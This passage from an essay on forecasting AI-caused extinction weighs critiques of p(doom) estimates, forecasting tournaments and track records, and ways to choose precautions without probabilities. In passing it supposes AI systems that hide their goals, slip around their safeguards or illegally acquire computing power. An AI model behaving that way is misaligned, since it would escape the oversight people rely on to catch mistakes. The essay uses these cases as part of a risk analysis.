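Lohn then considers a group of forecasters who gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.25. They might mean that the evidence is complete and a quarter of it points to extinction. Or they might mean that they have evidence of strength 0.001 for extinction and 0.003 against, and are ignorant about the remaining 0.996. The second case also gives 0.25, because 0.001 is a quarter of the 0.004 total evidence. But the Plausibility of extinction is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. A minister who hears only the 0.25 can't tell which case the forecasters mean.

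That seems an improvement on a bare p(doom), and it partly answers the objection, since the ignorance doesn't have to be assigned to any particular outcome. However, someone still has to estimate the 0.996, and a critic who doubts that experts can measure their expectations may well doubt that they can measure their ignorance too.

### Nothing to derive the number from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion similar to Deutsch's without using his philosophy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say there are only three known ways to persuade a skeptic of a probability.

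A forecaster can base an estimate on a group of past cases, called the *reference class*, as a car insurer does with accidents. For AI catastrophe, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that subjective probabilities need a reference class too, as the Cosmos Institute notes in its essay against p(doom). Someone who thinks of AI catastrophe as a new technology going wrong will start from a different number than someone who thinks of it as the extinction of a species.

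She can also deduce the probability from a model of how the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can combine both methods for asteroid impacts. They can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

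That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a late-2022 tournament in which AI experts and successful forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median estimate was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the forecasters.

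A good record on other questions isn't a reason to believe one forecaster over another about AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1 percent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet showing that she is the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

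Alexander's best argument has the same problem. He considers a 17 percent chance of a president's impeachment, as estimated by Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. He argues that this number is special because events to which the team gives 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who used it would do better than one who made up his own. Alexander thinks it is natural to call such a number the chance of the event, but if anyone has a metaphysical objection, he is willing to call it a "shmrobability", provided people use it in the same way. He puts the chance of AI killing everyone before 2100 at 20 percent.

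But the 17 percent was special because of the team's record and the agreement of others, and the 20 percent has neither. Alexander says that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held". His case is stronger when he defends them as a way of speaking. "Unlikely" could mean 5 percent or 25 percent, and a listener might act differently on the two, so a number saves her from having to ask.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one can give a probability to a unique event, but they object to using a probability of AI catastrophe in public policy. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that it can't do so with a number nobody can explain. Unlike Deutsch, they allow that better evidence could change this. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. In a comment on their essay in the newsletter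 AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that if estimates of the risk are so unreliable. He wrote that uncertainty cuts both ways. They could answer that they only compared two policies and gave no number, but comparing risks also requires evidence.

Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) doesn't specify what people will be doing about the danger. One can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, since people build the systems and companies try to make them controllable as part of making a good product. So two people with different estimates may agree about the technology but disagree about how governments will respond.

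### Disagreement between ideal reasoners

All these critics assume an ordinary forecaster with limited evidence and time. An essay posted on Less Wrong in 2026 argues that even a forecaster with unlimited computing power and perfect Bayesian reasoning would have a "non-canonical" p(doom). The author, who is not against Bayesian methods, calls a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific framework arrives at roughly the same value from the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical, because observations of orbits lead everyone to the same narrow range.

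The argument is that two frameworks can predict everything that has happened so far in AI equally well and still disagree about how it ends. Bayes' theorem then leaves everyone's odds unchanged. Solomonoff induction, which halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its program, doesn't settle whose starting odds were right, because a program's length depends on the programming language. If the hypotheses that lead to catastrophe are ten bits shorter than their rivals in one person's language and ten bits longer in another's, the first person favors catastrophe by 1,024 to 1 and the second opposes it by the same odds. The author illustrates such languages with Bostrom, who has compared building AGI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Yudkowsky, who replied with a parable about an asteroid.

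Even important new evidence may not bring the two closer to agreement. If an AI model finds many unknown security flaws, one person could see a dangerous new ability and the other a way to repair the world's software. The 2022 tournament is consistent with this, since its organizers reported that few participants changed their minds, even though there was money for persuading others.

A commenter objected with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants could still use physics to work out what will happen if they see a moon-sized one approaching. The author agreed about the meteor because the inhabitants would know the mechanism, but said that people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism. The commenter also thought the everyday world contains more than enough evidence about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the matter.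 The author replied that a large amount of evidence doesn't help unless the rival frameworks make different predictions.

The weak point of the argument is whether rival views predict different observations. Someone who thinks training produces hidden goals should expect researchers to find more of them in more capable systems, and someone who thinks it doesn't should expect fewer. The author recommends looking for cases like this, where rivals can agree in advance on an observable step towards catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on how much seeing it or not seeing it should change their views. Popper similarly asked scientists to say beforehand what would count against their theories.

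The essay also argues that some people define doom as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite period of history can establish that a loss is permanent. This is a good reason to ask about the probability of extinction by a given year instead.

### Two published estimates

The blogger Liam Robins has published his calculations twice, so readers can see what changed his estimate. He put his p(doom) at 3.38 percent in 2025 and at 17.42 percent about a year later, a sixfold increase in the odds. Both times he began with a list, compiled by Shapira, of eleven claims that would each avert catastrophe if true. One is that AGI isn't coming soon, and another is that humans will manage to control a superintelligence. Robins estimated the probability that each claim was false and multiplied these probabilities, which gave him about 37.5 percent the first time and 42.22 percent the second.

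In 2025 he had then cut the figure by more than a factor of ten. His reasons included the many failed prophecies of doom in the past and the silence of AI developers and officials, who would be the first to see warning signs. A year later he decided that these corrections had been a mistake. He kept only one, for the opinion of successful forecasters, whose median estimate for 2050 was 0.88 percent. He gave them a weight of 60 percent and himself the other 40:

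0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

Robins says that most of the increase came from changing the model, and his numbers confirm this. Applying the new formula to the old 37.5 percent would have given about 15.5 percent, so the new method accounts for about twelve of the fourteen percentage points, and what he had learned about the eleven claims accounts for the other two. He calls the 60 percent weight he gave the forecasters largely arbitrary. With the 80 percent he says he gave them a year earlier, the result would have been about 9 percent. The forecasters had also answered a different question, about an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

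Robins's estimate is an excellent example for critics of p(doom). It rose mostly because he changed his mind about how to calculate it, and an arbitrary choice in the last step could have halved it, so the two decimal places in 17.42 are meaningless. But Robins wrote out every step, which let him find what he considers an error and lets others find more. If he had only said that he was somewhat worried, nobody could have told that he was relying on the silence of officials. A critical rationalist can welcome this and still point out that Bayes' theorem played little part in it. Robins criticized his own reasoning and discarded the part that failed, which is how Popper thought people learn. The eleven claims and the reasons for dropping the corrections are worth arguing about, and they would be just as interesting without the final number.

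In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokes that he used a "rigorous Bayesian methodology" to reach the 2 percent probability of AI catastrophe he once gave. He took the geometric mean of the roughly 50 percent that his rationalist friends would consider sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends would, so that both groups would sneer at him equally. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 0.001, or about 2.2 percent, while the ordinary average is about 25 percent. People who combine the estimates of real experts also have to choose a kind of average, and when the estimates are this far apart, that choice can affect the result more than the experts' knowledge does.

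Aaronson's 2 percent was only for the scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone in pursuit of some pointless goal. He gives a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI plays some part, such as a nuclear war, but says he would first have to decide how large the part must be. He also warns people against concluding from all this that they should say nothing. In 2009 he told Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years, and he thought he was being as uncertain as anyone could be. He now believes that he demanded evidence only from those who expected dramatic change, and that he used his ignorance as an excuse to assume everything would stay roughly the same.

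## Forecasting records and decisions without probabilities

If nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, forecasts of AI progress should go wrong, and most recent ones have. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. A reader who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

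Todd was more bullish about AI than most. After joining a panel of forecasters in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He was further off about original mathematics. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind by the end of 2027. The median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was that this would not happen until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these problems.

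These misses show that the forecasters were wrong, but Deutsch claims more than that. Forecasters who all err in the same direction can find and correct the error. Todd found two such errors in his own work. He had placed his forecasts halfway between an older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he had not realized that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can be as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both. A critical rationalist also can't infer from past failures that the next forecast will fail, because that would be induction.

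Some forecasts came close. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. Todd expected only 32 percent a year later, so well-informed people's forecasts for the same test ranged from almost exactly right to badly wrong. The forecasters who came close on FrontierMath were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

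The best evidence for Popper's side comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest between superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes the answers to its first 38 questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of only 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Participants were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Raising every estimate of technological progress would have fixed the first error and made the second worse. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend,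 although the rule was helped by the many questions about things that change slowly.

### Why a good record doesn't carry over to extinction

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. Suppose she gives each of 1,000 events a probability of 20 percent. If about 200 of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level, and if 350 happen, her estimates were too low. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened at about the predicted rate, though the researchers found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

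Suppose the same forecaster also gives a 20 percent chance to human extinction from AI by 2100. If humanity survives, 200 of her 1,001 forecasts at 20 percent will have come true, or 19.98 percent. If it doesn't, 201 will have come true, or 20.08 percent. She is well calibrated either way, and would have been without the extinction forecast. Her record supports that forecast only if extinction is similar enough to the events she has already forecast, and her critics dispute that it is.

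The tournament's organizers couldn't wait for the outcomes of questions about years after 2030, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on those questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The AI experts' median estimate was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The superforecasters did worse on AI progress, but that is a weak reason to prefer the experts' estimate, because the institute found no significant correlation between individual participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

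Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader cited a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

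More recent figures have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares estimates from a panel of experts and four leading AI models of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The experts' estimate was 5 percent, and the models' median was 12.3 percent. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that people still need to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds of question.

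People can still use short-range questions to find out what they disagree about. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and others at 0.12 percent. They looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A critical rationalist could take part without having a credence, since she would only have to say which observations would count against her view.

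### Machines that create knowledge

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay by a follower of Deutsch other than Hackethal, argues that language models combine existing text and can't originate new explanations just by getting bigger. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which is a serious difficulty for this argument. The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to believe something similar, that the models weren't particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that the mathematical results show this is "clearly no longer the case".

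The essay also says that language models lack curiosity and don't choose their own problems. A follower of Deutsch could argue from this that a system that solves other people's problems is not a universal explainer. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the system can't produce new knowledge. A proof that nobody had before is new knowledge, whoever posed the problem, and many human mathematicians also work on problems they didn't choose. Anyone who still calls such proofs remixes should say what a machine would have to produce that wouldn't be a remix. Otherwise the theory is easy to vary, which is Deutsch's mark of a bad explanation.

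The objection to p(doom) doesn't depend on the premise that machines can't create knowledge. If they can, forecasting is harder, because the forecaster has to anticipate the machines' ideas as well as their developers'. But the premise was also a reason not to worry, since a system that can't have new ideas can't think of a new way around its safeguards. The results in mathematics therefore strengthen the case against forecasting doom, but also weaken that reason for calm.

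### Confidence in safety

If saying that AI will destroy humanity is prophecy, so is saying that it won't. *AGI isn't close* dismisses pessimism about AGI as prophecy but also states that "all the fear surrounding AGI is unnecessary". Knowing that would require knowing what future developers, and perhaps future AGIs, will think of. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) describes a seminar whose participants attacked him for taking seriously the idea that superintelligent machines might arrive within a century or so. To rule that out, they would have needed to know what people will not invent in that time. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who thinks AI will probably turn out fine, sensibly concludes that the difficulty of knowing how AI will go counts against extreme confidence in either direction.

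How far this applies to Hackethal depends on what he is optimistic about. He is skeptical of the "alleged" dangers of AGI, which is not the same as predicting safety. The forecast of a richer and safer future without long-term unemployment came from the follower of Deutsch who criticized *AI 2027*, not from Hackethal. In an online discussion about animal suffering, Hackethal said, "I don't use credences or justifications for ideas." He tentatively considers a view true as long as he knows of no criticism of it that he hasn't addressed. If he treats AI the same way, he doesn't need a forecast to reject the arguments for doom that he thinks he has refuted. But refuting those arguments wouldn't show that AGI will be safe. If he predicted that it will be, he would be prophesying by Deutsch's definition, even without giving a probability.

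People who expect doom can also follow Hackethal's rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a book that if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone will die. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out that the book defends this claim, not the separate claim that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. Yudkowsky and Soares could hold their view tentatively until somebody produces a criticism they can't answer. If people gave up credences, they would stop estimating p(doom) but would still have to argue about whether doom will happen.

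The usual reply is that Deutsch's optimism is an explanation, not a forecast. Deutsch holds that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that people who are free to criticize one another can create the knowledge they lack. AI developers would do this by noticing a fault, proposing a remedy, testing it and trying again. Flying became safe in this way, as investigators learned from each crash and airlines changed their procedures. But Deutsch's explanation implies only that people can prevent a catastrophe if they notice their mistakes in time. A system that hides its goals makes mistakes harder to notice, and nobody can learn from an extinction. New knowledge also creates new dangers, since, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) writes, a deeper understanding of the world gives people ever more power to damage it as well as to improve it. Deutsch's explanation is therefore a better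 reason to look for faults in AI systems than to expect that someone will find them.

### A precaution that costs 1

People have to choose precautions even if they refuse to state probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would fully avert a loss of 50. If the probability of the loss is p, the precaution saves 50p on average, so it pays when:

50p > 1, or p > 0.02

Someone who declines the precaution therefore seems to believe that the probability is below 2 percent, whatever she says about credences.

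She may have declined for another reason, such as doubting that the precaution would work. If it has only a 10 percent chance of averting the loss, it saves 5p on average, so it is worth taking only if the probability of the loss exceeds 20 percent. This is a good reply in practice, because people who oppose a pause in AI development, for example, often think a pause would fail. But the reply doesn't apply to a precaution that everyone agrees would work.

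Hackethal also raised a different objection to arguments of this kind in the discussion about animals. He compared them to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving would be so terrible. He wrote that imagining a severe enough punishment can make up for even the smallest chance that God exists. By the same logic, people should avoid stepping on rocks in case rocks can suffer. In the example above, raising the loss from 50 to 50 million would lower the threshold from 2 percent to one in 50 million. The objection is strong against anyone who relies on the size of the loss alone, but much weaker against a threshold of 2 percent. There is also an explanation of how AI training could produce dangerous goals, whereas nobody has explained how a rock could suffer.

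Critical rationalists instead choose policies by criticizing the explanations behind them, which is often enough to rank precautions. Suppose a government can either pay outside experts to test AI models for hidden goals or build shelters. Shelters would be little use against a superintelligent AI trying to kill the survivors. Testing could reveal a problem while there is still time to fix it, and the government can stop paying for it if it turns out to be useless. These are reasons to prefer testing that don't require a p(doom). The tournament provides some support for this. Its AI experts and superforecasters gave extinction probabilities that differed by a factor of nearly eight, yet Hadshar reports that both groups gave the most to AI when dividing an imaginary $10,000 among the risks to humanity.

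The choice is harder if the alternative to testing is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can use AI to make a deadly virus. Suppose each precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50, the government can afford only one, and nobody has an unanswered criticism of either. A critical rationalist could look for a third plan, such as a cheaper version of both. If she can't find one, she will want to know which disaster is more likely, which is a judgement of probability even if she doesn't put a number on it.

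Criticism also doesn't determine how much to pay. If the price of testing rises from 1 to 30, the explanations of the danger and of how testing helps stay the same. At some point a critical rationalist will object that the tests cost too much, and whether she is right depends on how likely the loss is. If she would pay 1 but not 30, she is acting as if the probability were between 2 and 60 percent. She may have no grounds for a narrower range, but a Bayesian may have none either. At a price of 5, the tests are worth buying if the probability is above 10 percent. The government would then refuse if it accepted the expert panel's 5 percent and pay if it accepted the AI models' 12.3 percent, but neither group has a record on catastrophes that would help it choose.
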